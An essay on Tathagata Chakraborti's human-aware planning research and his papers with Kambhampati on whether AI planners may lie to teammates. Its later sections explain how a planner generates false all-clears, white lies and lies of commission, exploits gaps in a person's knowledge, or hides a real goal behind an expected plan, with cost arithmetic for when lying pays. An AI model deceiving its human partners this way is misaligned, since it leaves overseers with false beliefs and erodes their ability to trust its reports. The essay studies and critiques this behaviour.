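# Tathagata Chakraborti on AI systems that model their human partners

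## Chakraborti's work and how an AI models its partner

Tathagata Chakraborti is a computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. He studies planners that work alongside people and therefore keep a model of what those people want, can do and believe. He entered the doctoral programme at Arizona State University in 2013 and worked in Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory. In 2016 he won an IBM PhD fellowship, and he said in an ASU News profile about it, *Improving robot-human collaboration with the help of IBM*, that he "wouldn't be surprised" if he ended up at IBM. He finished his thesis, *Foundations of Human-Aware Planning: A Tale of Three Models*, in 2018, and by January 2019 he was at IBM Research AI. He was still at IBM Research in October 2025, when he co-wrote *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool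 Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well 15 language models extract answers from the data that software tools return. His dblp bibliography page, *Tathagata Chakraborti*, lists one other 2025 paper, about robots that notice missing steps in a task a person is teaching them.

### Symbiosis

Chakraborti called his goal symbiosis, meaning that humans and AI work together so that each makes up for the other's limits. In *Planning for Symbiotic Action*, a two-page summary of his doctoral work, Chakraborti (2016) treated robots as colleagues more than as teammates. A colleague has its own tasks but shares the building and the equipment. Such a robot can predict when a person will need a shared resource and settle for a worse plan to stay out of the way, take advantage of a change the person is about to make, or negotiate over when each will use the resource.

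The robot can also help without being asked. It looks for a part of the person's predicted plan that a more efficient joint plan could replace, and steps in. Since the person doesn't know that help is coming, the robot has to leave the earlier part of their plan unchanged and bring about the state they meant to reach. All of this depends on a good guess about what the person intends to do.

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) complained that the debate over AI augmenting or replacing people had shrunk to a debate about lost jobs. They argued that a main purpose of AI is to overcome human limitations, for instance in medicine or disaster response, and that many of these uses make no sense without a human involved. They also thought the hard part of such collaboration is cognitive. A planner on a rescue team has to consider what people believe, unlike one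 exploring the seabed alone.

### Whose model of what

In planning, a model is a full statement of a problem. It contains the starting state, the goal, and the available actions, each with its cost, required conditions and effects. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinity if the plan fails to reach the goal. An optimal plan reaches the goal at the lowest possible cost.

A planner that works alone needs one such model. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes what changes when a person joins in. A model's superscript shows whom it describes (R for the robot or other AI, H for the human), and its subscript shows who holds it. A model without a subscript is a party's model of itself.

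| Model | What it contains | What the AI uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| M^R | The AI's own goals, abilities and picture of the situation | Planning its own actions |
| M^H_r | The AI's estimate of the human's goals and abilities | Proactive help, and keeping out of the human's way |
| M^R_h | The human's picture of the AI's goals, abilities and situation | Explicable behaviour and explanation |

M^R_h is in the human's head, so the AI can only work with an estimate of it, which is a belief about a belief. Sometimes this estimate is easy to make. For example, if a robot and its commander set out with the same map, the robot can assume that the commander still has the original map in mind. In other settings, the AI has to learn the model from past interactions.

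Kambhampati illustrates the last row of the table with a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander directs it from outside. Debris has blocked the shortest path, and only the robot knows this. The robot can clear the debris and take the path the commander expects. This is explicable behaviour, in which the robot picks a plan that works in M^R and whose cost in M^R_h is close to that of the best plan the commander can think of. Alternatively, the robot can take the route that is now best and tell the commander what has changed.

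### Explanation as model reconciliation

The second option requires a theory of what to tell the person. Earlier planners explained a plan by justifying it in their own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues called this a soliloquy in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Such an explanation helps an engineer who already knows the system. To anyone else, the plan looks odd because their model differs from the planner's, so the explanation should address that difference.

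1. Write M^R and M^R_h as sets of small statements, such as "the corridor is clear at the start" or "driving requires a tucked arm".
2. List the statements on which the two sets disagree. Each disagreement is a possible edit to the human's model.
3. Starting from M^R_h, search through combinations of edits for the smallest set E that makes the plan optimal in the edited model.
4. Give E to the human as the explanation.

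Writing C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan in M, the requirement is

C(π, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E).

The group's book, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), keeps this definition. Because the definition requires the plan to be optimal, not just to work, the explanation is contrastive, meaning that it justifies the plan against every alternative at once.

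Step 2 contains the condition that matters most for what follows. An edit may add to the human's model only what M^R contains, and may delete only what M^R lacks. Chakraborti and colleagues write that "all these changes are consistent with the model of the planner." The search can therefore only move the human's model towards the robot's. It also always finds a solution, because in the worst case the robot discloses every difference, the two models coincide, and the plan is optimal in both. The mathematics of optimality doesn't require the designer to impose this condition, and without it the same search can return lies.

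An honest explanation can still be incomplete. The 2017 paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks its arm first. Telling the person that driving requires a tucked arm makes the plan optimal in their model, without any mention of the torso. But if the person later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan will seem wrong again. The paper also defines a longer kind of explanation, called minimally monotonic, that remains valid after any later disclosure. For Fetch, it would add that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

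The procedure relies heavily on two assumptions, that M^R_h is known and that the human is as good as the machine at finding optimal plans. On the first, a later survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), acknowledges that the mental model is the version of the problem that the AI *believes* the user has. If that belief is wrong, the robot may explain something the person already knew and leave out what puzzled them.

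### Three blocked routes

The rescue scenario in the 2018 essay shows how honesty can make an explanation longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the commander's map shows three routes to the target through a door on the left, with costs of 6, 7 and 8, and a detour with a cost of 12. Since the earthquake, a separate pile of rubble has blocked each of the three routes, so the robot takes the detour. This looks absurd to the commander, who expects a cost of 6.

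The robot has three true facts to offer, one for each pile.

| Piles the robot reports | Cheapest route left on the commander's map | Does the detour look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the second, only the third, or the second and third | 6 | No |
| Only the first, or the first and third | 7 | No |
| The first and second | 8 | No |
| All three | 12 | Yes |

Reporting only one or two piles would still leave a route on the map that looks better than the detour. The shortest honest explanation therefore has three facts, and with ten such routes it would have ten. That length is a problem when the radio link is poor or the commander has other teams to direct.

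The robot can also shorten its explanation without deceiving the commander by changing its plan. Suppose it can clear the third route for a total cost of 14 or the first for a total of 20, but can't move the second pile. If it clears the third route, it needs to report only the first two piles, because the third route is then the best one on the commander's map. If it clears the first, it doesn't need to report anything. With a penalty p for each reported fact, the totals are 12 + 3p for the detour, 14 + 2p for clearing the third route and 20 for clearing the first. The detour has the lowest total when p is below 2, and clearing the third route has the lowest when p is between 2 and 3. Above 3, the robot should clear the first route, as the commander expected from the start.

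Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati built a planner that makes this trade while it plans, and presented it in 2019 in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*. Because the planner can choose a different plan, its explanations can be shorter than the shortest one for the robot's original plan. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019) adds communication by action, in which the human also updates their picture of the robot by watching what it does. The paper translates the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem that existing software can solve. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) gave balancing a journal treatment in *Planning with mental models*.

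### Do people explain plans this way?

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, put the theory to people in two studies, which they presented at the 2019 conference on Human-Robot Interaction. (The main title is the same as that of the 2017 paper.)

In one study, 22 students recruited by email played the robot. Each saw 12 plans, with the true map next to a teammate's faulty one, and marked changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Twelve participants had no further constraint and mostly reported every difference between the maps. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as they needed, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations, the kind the algorithm computes.

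This support is weaker than it looks because participants were asked to annotate a map. The task could show which map changes people choose, but little about whether they would choose to explain by correcting a map. Participants agreed more readily that map updates were necessary than sufficient, and many added free text. Some compared the plan's cost with the cost of a particular alternative, which the basic algorithm doesn't do.

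In the other study, 27 participants played the commander. They looked at a robot's plan on a possibly outdated map and judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who requested one mostly judged correctly, even when the explanation covered only the actions in the plan and so, in some cases, showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best. This is the most telling result because it suggests that people were reasoning from the explanation rather than simply agreeing.

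The study also put numbers on the trade-off between explaining and conforming. These are averages over the problems participants saw:

| Plan | Facts in the explanation | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | None | 16 |

When the robot did exactly what the commander expected, its plan cost nearly tripled. Participants requested explanations considerably less often, but still did so about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking a plan by eye and to the scoring, which let participants give up 5 points to avoid risking a larger loss. Balanced plans drew about as many requests as optimal ones, so on that measure the compromise didn't help the human until the robot gave its explanation.

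Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But the robot never proposed an unworkable plan, and every explanation it gave was true, so the study doesn't show whether people would have trusted the robot less if it had been less trustworthy.

### The human as more than an observer

In all of this work, the human observes the AI and receives corrections. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, object that the original framework treats the human as a "passive observer" trying to make sense of an AI's decisions, which covers only a small part of human-AI interaction. Two of the three authors had helped build that framework. Their objection fits the work on explanation better than it fits Chakraborti's earlier papers, where the human has a plan and the robot helps with it or avoids interfering with it.

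Their extension has six models, three for each party. Each party has a model of itself, a model of the other, and a view of the joint task as a whole. The extension also includes M*, the true task, which neither party knows. Information can now flow both ways, so the AI can correct a human who is wrong about the task, and the human can correct the AI by advice or demonstration.

M* also shows a limit of the honesty condition. Model reconciliation guarantees that an explanation agrees with M^R, but M^R can be wrong. If a robot's sensors register a shadow as rubble, its report of a blocked corridor will meet the condition, and the commander will cross a usable route off the map. The 2017 paper allowed the human to dispute an explanation and perhaps change the robot's model instead, but its algorithms edit only the human's model.

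## Three ways to mislead a teammate, and what 147 people thought of them

A planner that can predict what a person will do with one set of beliefs can also predict what they would do with another, including a false one. It can then search for the beliefs that would lead to the best result. Chakraborti and Kambhampati built their 2018 essay around three cases of this, all set in an earthquake-damaged building where two teammates are searching one floor for victims. Chakraborti notes in the essay that every case comes from slightly modified versions of algorithms he had developed as a student.

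### A false all-clear

In the first case, one teammate doesn't know where the other is heading. Radio bandwidth is scarce, and negotiating how to divide the floor would take several messages. Instead, the first teammate falsely reports in one message that a certain area has already been explored and is clear. The other then moves to the right, leaving the upper half of the floor to the first.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this belief shaping. The planner chooses a message for its effect on the teammate's beliefs, and so on what the teammate does next, just as an ordinary planner chooses an action for its effect on the world, such as opening a door. The method works with both true and false messages. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), the revised version of the essay, adds that the sender could have sent the correct information instead, and the only advantage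 it gives for this lie is that it may be shorter.

### One false fact for three true ones

In the second case, rubble blocks three of the robot's routes, and an honest explanation of its detour has to mention every pile. Suppose the robot instead tells the commander that the door on the left is blocked. This is false, but all three routes that look better than the detour run through that door, so one false statement removes them all from the commander's map and leaves the detour as the best route.

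Using the earlier cost figures and the same penalty p for each reported fact, the detour plus the lie totals 12 + p. At any positive p, that is less than the total for the honestly explained detour or for clearing the third route. It is also less than the total for clearing the first route until p reaches 8. A planner that minimised this total and was free to lie would therefore lie at every penalty between 0 and 8, including those at which an honest planner would have cleared some rubble.

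Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a white lie. In Arizona State University's *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019), a news article about the research, Kambhampati compares such lies to being polite about a meal someone has cooked for you. The comparison is loose, because the robot's lie saves airtime instead of sparing someone's feelings, and it leaves the person directing a rescue with a false map.

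Model reconciliation allows an edit only if it moves the human's model towards the robot's, and a designer produces the lie by removing that condition. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, a companion paper by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, distinguishes two kinds of lie that can result. In its example, a supervisor asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool and wonders why it is taking a roundabout route. The honest explanation has two facts, each about a pile of rubble, but the robot could instead tell either of two lies that take one statement each. It could deny that there is a door to the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this a lie of omission because it removes a true statement from the supervisor's model, although the term ordinarily refers to staying silent, not to a flat denial. Or the robot could invent rubble in the doorway, which is a lie of commission.

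More inventive lies need material from outside both models. The companion paper gives the example of a Wumpus, a monster from a textbook AI puzzle, lurking near the pool. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing methods from software that invents storylines by looking up related words. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* adds large language models as another possible source.

Both works point out that the truth is easier to compute. An honest search considers only the statements on which the two models disagree, while a search for lies of commission has no such limit. Suppose each model has 30 statements and the models disagree on six, three only in the robot's model and three only in the human's. The honest search has at most 2^6 = 64 combinations of edits to check. The search for lies can add or remove any of the 33 different statements in the two models, which gives 2^33, or more than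 eight billion, possible models even without new statements.

But these are worst cases. A white lie is meant to be short, so a planner can try single edits first, and there are 33 of those. A search for an honest three-fact explanation may have to check all six single edits, 15 pairs and 20 triples, or 41 candidates in all. Honesty can therefore lose its computational advantage when the true explanation is long, which is when a short lie would save the most explaining.

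The companion paper also removes a second requirement, that the plan be optimal in the robot's own model. This goes further than the white lie, in which the commander wrongly believes the left door is blocked but correctly concludes that the detour is the best route. Without this requirement, the same search can make a bad plan look like the best one available.

A robot can also deceive without editing the human's model. In the companion paper's last variation, it climbs over the rubble and takes the route the supervisor expects, so the supervisor asks for no explanation. But the robot's real goal is to relax by the pool, and the best plan for that looks the same as the best plan for taking the photograph. A plan is explicable if it matches what the human expects, and the human may expect it for the wrong reason.

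Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that someone has to program these lies deliberately. They make one exception, for what a minimal explanation leaves out, like the torso in the Fetch example.

### A blocked path

In the third case, nobody says anything false. One teammate needs to reach the left block but has no key to the door. The other has a key and is about to take a path on the right. The teammate without the key blocks that path, so the other has to unlock the door, and then follows them through. The teammate with the key takes a less efficient route without knowing why.

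This is stigmergy, which means influencing a partner by changing the shared surroundings instead of communicating. Chakraborti and Kambhampati trace it to "planning for serendipity", a 2015 technique for the kind of unrequested help described earlier. In both, the robot predicts how a change in the surroundings will affect the person's plan, but they differ in who benefits. The change makes the person's plan take less effort in the 2015 work and more in the rescue scenario.

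### The survey

Chakraborti and Kambhampati put the three cases to 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each. Participants looked at the floor plan and rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. For each case, one statement was that the behaviour was fine because of what it achieved, and another was that it was fine even if a replay at the end would probably reveal it to the teammate.

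The remaining statement concerned an alternative to the white lie. The explainer says that the left and right blocks aren't connected in the upper part of the map, instead of listing the piles of rubble. This is accurate, but the explainer didn't reason in those terms when making the plan.

In group C1, 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate. In C2, 50 people judged a robot that misled a human. In C3, 48 people imagined misleading a robot.

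| Behaviour | C1: misleading a human | C2: robot misleads a human | C3: misleading a robot | If the teammate will probably find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | Split into two camps | Split into two camps | Split into two camps | Little change |
| White lie | Mostly agreement | Mostly agreement | About 60% approve | Approval disappears, except in C3 |
| Blocking the path | Ambivalent | More support than in C1 | About 60% approve | Support falls, but is still highest in C3 |
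| Accurate explanation not used in planning | Over half approve, 15% object | About 10 points more support than in C1 | About 20 points more support than in C1 | Not asked |

When Chakraborti and Kambhampati pooled the answers, they found two camps in every group, one for misleading a teammate and one against. The pooled answers were nearly identical in C1 and C2, and about 10 points more favourable in C3. The two researchers concluded that people find the question difficult whether or not a robot is involved.

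Summaries of the survey have tended to leave out this division between two camps. Arizona State University reported that public perception was positive towards AI lying for the greater good, which matches part of the 2019 version's conclusion but also leaves out the effect of being found out. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives a more careful summary, describing lay people as open to such deception when it is "guaranteed to lead to higher team utility."

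Participants approved of telling a human teammate a white lie that benefited the team, but not when the human was likely to find out. Discovery changes neither the lie nor its benefit, so some of the approval must have depended on secrecy. Participants still approved when the teammate likely to find out was a robot, perhaps because people don't expect a robot to resent white lies.

The support for the accurate explanation may matter most for design. Chakraborti and Kambhampati present it as a test of whether people mind an explanation constructed after the fact, and few did. But it is also short and true. If one accurate sentence about the missing connection can replace the list of rubble piles, the robot has no need to lie about the door. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* notes that after-the-fact explanations could also count as lying, since the planner never used the model they describe,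 but most participants evidently didn't see them that way.

### Weaknesses of the design

Nobody in the survey answered as the person deceived. Participants in C1 and C3 imagined themselves telling the lie, and those in C2 watched a robot tell it. This complicates the most interesting comparison, between C1 and C2, because the groups differ both in whether the deceiver is a human or a robot and in whether participants are judging their own imagined conduct or somebody else's. If people excuse themselves more readily than others, and robots more readily than humans, the two effects could cancel out and produce the near-identical answers. The comparison between C1 and C3 is cleaner, since only the teammate changes.

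The statements also presented the benefit as certain. Participants rated whether a lie was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance". But in a real rescue, if someone gives a false all-clear and then gets hurt before reaching the area, nobody will look for victims there. Every statement also described the behaviour as fine, so participants who tend to agree with whatever they read would have counted as supporters of deception.

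The statements about stigmergy were worded incorrectly. Both refer to providing "this untrue information", but the teammate who blocks the path provides no information. They also describe the act as improving team performance, but in the scenario one person reaches a goal at the other's expense. Participants may have been rating the blocked path, or a lie they assumed they had missed.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that some answers didn't vary "significantly" between groups, but report no test statistics. In a group of 48, 60% approval is about 29 people, and sampling error gives a range of roughly 46% to 74%. Two groups of this size would have to differ by about 20 points on a statement for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The extra support for the accurate explanation is about that large in C3 but well below it in C2. The pooled 10-point difference comes from more answers, but each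 person gave seven of them, so they are not independent. In the 2019 version, Chakraborti and Kambhampati changed their description of support for stigmergy in C3 from "significantly positive" to "relatively more positive".

The survey is good evidence that people disagree about these cases, but weaker evidence about how many approve or how much their views change when a robot is involved.

### Later surveys and experiments

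In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) filled the most obvious gap with a larger survey that cast some participants as the target. They recruited 810 people in the United States, also on Mechanical Turk, and kept the 424 who passed attention checks and finished. The loss of nearly half the sample is a reason for caution about the earlier survey, for which Chakraborti and Kambhampati report no attention checks.

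Each participant read five stories about deception at work. The deceiver was a human in all five stories for some participants and an AI in all five for the others. In one story, a marketing system designs an offer to exploit people who think that a quarter is more than a third. Depending on the group, the deception benefited the participant, targeted the participant, or involved only other people. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how morally permissible the deception was.

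Whether the deceiver was a human or an AI made almost no difference to the rating, an estimated 0.02 points. This fits the similarity between C1 and C2, but here the participant's role didn't change along with the deceiver. Being the target rather than a bystander lowered the rating by 0.27 points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most about 0.7 points. However, the deceivers in these stories were working for an employer or client, and the person they deceived was not a teammate who was supposed to share in the benefit.

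How people judge a deception seems to depend a lot on its purpose. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave each of 498 people one of three stories and asked them to rate the deception from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve).

| What the robot does | Mean approval | Share who called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon | +22.7 | 55% |
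| Complains to a co-worker of soreness it can't feel | −39.3 | 55% |
| Secretly films a guest while cleaning a rented house | −74.6 | 73% |

The only outright lie about the world was the only behaviour with a positive average rating. Most participants who justified it said it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. Opinions still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points. In the filming story, most participants thought someone besides the robot was also being deceptive, usually the homeowner.

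These results don't transfer easily to the rescue team, because the lie to the woman is for her own sake, while the lie about the door is for efficiency. Rosero and colleagues also used only one story for each type of deception, so we can't tell from the figures whether people were responding to the type of deception, the setting or the stakes.

People may also disapprove of feigned feelings more when they read about them than when they encounter them in person. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* reports a field study in which older adults met an emotionally expressive robot. In interviews, 79% said they didn't find it emotionally deceptive, though the researchers had deliberately kept the deception mild. The 21% who did all showed medium or high attachment to the robot.

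Less is known about lying to a machine, the situation in C3. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 people in the United States about 100 practices, 20 of which concerned the treatment of AI itself. Participants found thanking an AI assistant the most acceptable, but they also accepted shutting down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing. This fits Chakraborti and Kambhampati's guess that people in C3 gave a robot's losses less weight than a human's gains. However, perceived dishonesty was one of five qualities that together predicted how acceptable people found the practices, along with risk, benefit, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. People might therefore object to lying to a robot because they object to dishonesty, even if they care little about the robot.

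The ratings of lies so far all come from people who read about them, but Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) tricked their participants in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*. They built a robot arm that holds out a mock ice cream cone on a rod and pulls it away when someone reaches for it, as Turkish ice cream vendors do. They recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each person had one straightforward handover and one full of tricks, in random order and with no warning about deception.

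People reported more pleasure and engagement with the tricks, and rated the robot as slightly more competent. But they also found it less reliable, less ethical, less transparent and less benevolent, and felt less safe with it. Making the routine longer or shorter didn't change this pattern. People who eventually got the cone didn't feel detectably safer than those who never did.

A playful trick in a laboratory is very different from a rescue, and each person experienced it only once. People also notice the trick immediately, whereas a false report about a door works only while the commander believes it. The experiment therefore corresponds most closely to the survey's questions about being found out, where approval of the white lie had disappeared among people who imagined telling it to a human.

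## The ethical argument about lying for the greater good

Public approval of a lie doesn't settle whether anyone should build a robot that tells it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati first separate this question from the value alignment problem, in which an AI pursues a goal that someone misstated or the AI misunderstood.

### A shared goal can still lead to a lie

Chakraborti and Kambhampati see nothing wrong with the goal in the rescue cases. Both teammates want to search the floor quickly, and the robot knows it. The robot lies because it has more information or computing power than its partner and has worked out that a lie would help. In the 2019 version, they attribute this to models that people "misused" rather than misspecified.

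One proposed method of value alignment is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. But a robot that had correctly inferred the commander's wish for a quick search would still have a reason to lie about the door. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also doubt that the method aligns values well. Most real situations involve several people with conflicting values, the same behaviour can have many explanations, and companies tend to build products that serve their own profits.

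But a correctly stated goal would surely include the commander's wish not to be deceived. In the rubble example, the planner assigned the same penalty p to a false statement as to a true one. Suppose the designer adds a penalty d for each lie, so the detour plus the lie totals 12 + p + d. Without d, the lie has its biggest advantage at p = 3, where it totals 15 and the best honest option totals 20. Any d above 5 therefore keeps the robot honest at every value of p. On this view, the robot lied because its designer left the commander's wish out of the goal, which is a value alignment problem after all.

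This is a good objection to the planner as described, but it doesn't cover every case. The commander may mind being deceived only a little. If d is 2 and that accurately measures how much the commander minds, the robot still lies whenever p is between 1 and 6, and nobody has misstated the goal. It also isn't obvious that honesty should be traded off against other goals. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that Kantians condemn all lies, while utilitarians accept some for the greater good. A Kantian would forbid the false statement whatever it saved, and learning more about the commander's preferences wouldn't settle that dispute.

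So the distinction holds, but in fewer cases than Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest. It applies when the commander would knowingly accept some lies for a faster search. But then the designer could ask the commander beforehand. Guessing would be a mistake, given how sharply the survey participants disagreed.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also consider what changes when the liar is a machine. If a human team's rules call for lies, a person has to tell them and live with having done so, whereas a robot needn't feel bad. This doesn't help the person being lied to. A human's reluctance to lie also protects the people around them, and a planner has no such reluctance unless someone programs it in.

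### Ethical debate or better algorithms

They conclude that the remedy is "a collective reckoning of the ethics of human-machine interactions" rather than new algorithms. Their own earlier work makes this hard to accept as it stands, because the honesty condition in model reconciliation is part of the algorithm and already rules out the lie about the door. If that condition applied to every message instead of only to explanations, it would also prevent the false all-clear. Kambhampati himself told Arizona State University that, because people make these systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate".

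A rule about statements would still miss many cases. The teammate who blocks the corridor states nothing, and a minimal explanation can leave someone with a false belief that the robot knows about. In the companion paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe a variant in which the robot questions a person to find gaps in their knowledge, then exploits those gaps to shorten its explanation. They call this "worrisome" but legitimate by the usual standards for explanations. To prevent it, an engineer would have to specify which false beliefs the robot must correct. That depends on what a partner is entitled to know, so the call for ethical debate seems right here, though the debate would then have to lead to a new algorithm.

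### The comparison with medicine

Chakraborti and Kambhampati describe medicine as perhaps the only human setting in which people consider lies acceptable or even necessary, although Kambhampati's own example of politeness about a meal suggests that there are others. Their oldest source is the *Decorum*, an ancient Greek text on how physicians should behave. It advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, including their present condition and prospects, because many patients have become worse after learning them. The 2018 essay puts this passage under the heading "The Hippocratic Oath", a different text, and the 2019 version corrects the heading.

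They also quote the nineteenth-century physician Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag, and that the doctor should give only as much of either as is good for the patient. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own position on robots is "similarly patronizing", and that it depends on how competent the AI is and how sure it can be of a lie's consequences. Kambhampati gives the everyday example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

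The comparison is weaker for the rescue robot. Holmes and the *Decorum* defend withholding the truth, while the robot makes a false statement. The reasons also differ, since a doctor may fear that a bad prognosis will demoralise a patient and slow their recovery, whereas hearing about three piles of rubble would take the commander longer but do no harm.

Doctors and patients also lie to hide mistakes, such as a patient's failure to follow a treatment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati set those lies aside and compare the robot to a doctor with bad news, who knows more than the patient about what is happening and what may follow. That distinction would be hard to maintain in practice, because a robot allowed to replace a long true explanation with a short false one could use the same permission to hide a poor plan, and the commander would hear the same sentence either way. Chakraborti and Kambhampati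 add that support for hiding bad news has fallen a lot among both doctors and patients, although people may judge machines differently.

Medical and human-machine relationships also differ in how they end. Chakraborti and Kambhampati draw on research that describes medical treatment as a kind of show. The doctor directs it, the patient knowingly plays along, and both expect the patient to end up healthy and independent of the doctor. A doctor can then defend concealment as a way of restoring the patient's autonomy. They concede that human-machine relationships generally lack this expected return to independence. The commander has no illness to recover from and loses some control of the search when the robot lies. The researchers also write that medicine has historically put autonomy ahead of doing good and avoiding harm, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the *Decorum*.

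### Two court cases about consent

Chakraborti and Kambhampati use two English cases, both loosely described, to ask what a patient is consenting to if a doctor hides part of the truth.

In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), a surgeon and an apothecary re-broke a patient's leg after another surgeon had set it. The patient sued them for ignorant and unskilful treatment and won £500. Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that the first treatment had also gone wrong, but the evidence suggested otherwise. The first surgeon testified that the leg had been healing well. He had a reputation to protect, but another apothecary, who had attended the patient for nine weeks, agreed that the bones were well united. He also recalled that even the defendants had at first said the patient had been in good hands. The judges found that breaking the leg without consent departed from surgeons' accepted practice.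 The case therefore supports a duty to ask for consent, but it did not involve a well-meant lie.

The more useful case is the House of Lords' *Chester v. Afshar* (2004). It was a civil claim for negligence, although Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that the court found the surgeon "guilty". Afshar, a neurosurgeon, operated on Chester's back without warning her of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage. He operated skilfully, but the damage occurred. The trial judge found that Chester wouldn't have had the operation when she did if Afshar had warned her, but not that she would have refused it altogether. The risk would have been the same on another day with another surgeon.

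Under the usual rules on causation, this made it hard to say that the missing warning had caused the injury. The Lords still decided, by three to two, that she should receive damages. Hughes later summarised the decision in *Crossman v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, saying that the majority had modified those rules to vindicate the patient's right of choice.

The case resembles the white lie about the door. The robot's detour is the best route, and a commander who knew about all three piles would have approved it, so one could argue that the lie makes no difference. Lord Steyn, in the majority, said that the rule requiring informed consent serves both to help prevent injuries that a patient wasn't willing to risk and to ensure respect for the patient's autonomy and dignity. A patient who would have agreed anyway still has a claim to that respect.

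Lord Bingham dissented because he didn't think the law should award potentially very large damages when the missing warning hadn't been shown to leave the patient physically worse off. But he too accepted that the surgeon had breached his duty to warn. Lord Steyn allowed that a surgeon might be excused in "wholly exceptional cases" where silence was objectively in the patient's best interests. Saving a few seconds of radio time is very unlikely to qualify. The parallel is imperfect because Afshar left out information while the robot makes it up, which makes the robot's conduct harder to defend.

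In the companion paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati offer designers a choice between avoiding deception and getting people's consent in advance to an AI that may deceive them for the greater good.

### Trust over many missions

If the commander consented to such lies, the robot's true reports would become less useful too. Suppose the left door really is blocked on 10% of missions, and the robot always reports it. On a third of the other missions, the robot falsely gives the same report because it is shorter than the true explanation. The commander then hears that the door is blocked on 40% of missions, but the report is true on only a quarter of those. A commander who knows about the arrangement should stop relying on the report, even when it is true.

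Placebos have a similar problem. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give three conditions for prescribing one:

- the illness is known to respond well to placebos;
- the alternatives are ineffective or risky;
- the patient has a strong need for some prescription.

They cite an edition of David Hume's essays for these conditions, presumably by mistake, since Hume died in 1776. The white lie could meet the first and last conditions, because the planner expects it to work and the commander has asked for an explanation. It fails the middle one if the robot can clear a route or accurately describe the missing connection in one sentence. The false all-clear also fails the middle condition, since a true message was possible.

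A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and that trust is likely to erode once people know that doctors deceive them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this "cumulative harm", a term from the philosopher Sissela Bok. The 2018 essay mentions the idea only briefly. In 2019, they added that it "does not bode well" for the greater-good argument, because most dealings between people and machines will be part of a longer relationship.

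The 2019 version also adds a citation on the other side, to *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017), a book chapter by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. Gizmodo identifies Isaac as a lecturer in mind and cognition at the University of Edinburgh and Bridewell as a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory. As Chakraborti and Kambhampati summarise the argument, a robot's deception for the greater good can be ethical, depending on the motive behind it. Judging lies by motive may distinguish the rescue robot from a fraudster, but it doesn't answer Bok's objection, because well-meant lies also erode trust when people discover them.

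Chakraborti and Kambhampati also changed their plans for future research. In 2018, they wanted to know whether higher stakes, such as lives saved, would alter people's judgements. In 2019, they proposed using game theory to model trust over longer relationships. The proposal is in tension with their claim that the remedy isn't algorithmic, since a planner would need such a model to take trust into account.

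In a very simple model, a lie saves s, the partner discovers it with probability q, and the team then loses T in cooperation. On average, the lie is worthwhile only if s is greater than qT. In the rubble example at p = 3, the lie saves 5. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the lie is worthwhile only if T is below 50. If the team replays the mission afterwards and the chance is 90%, T has to be below about 5.6.

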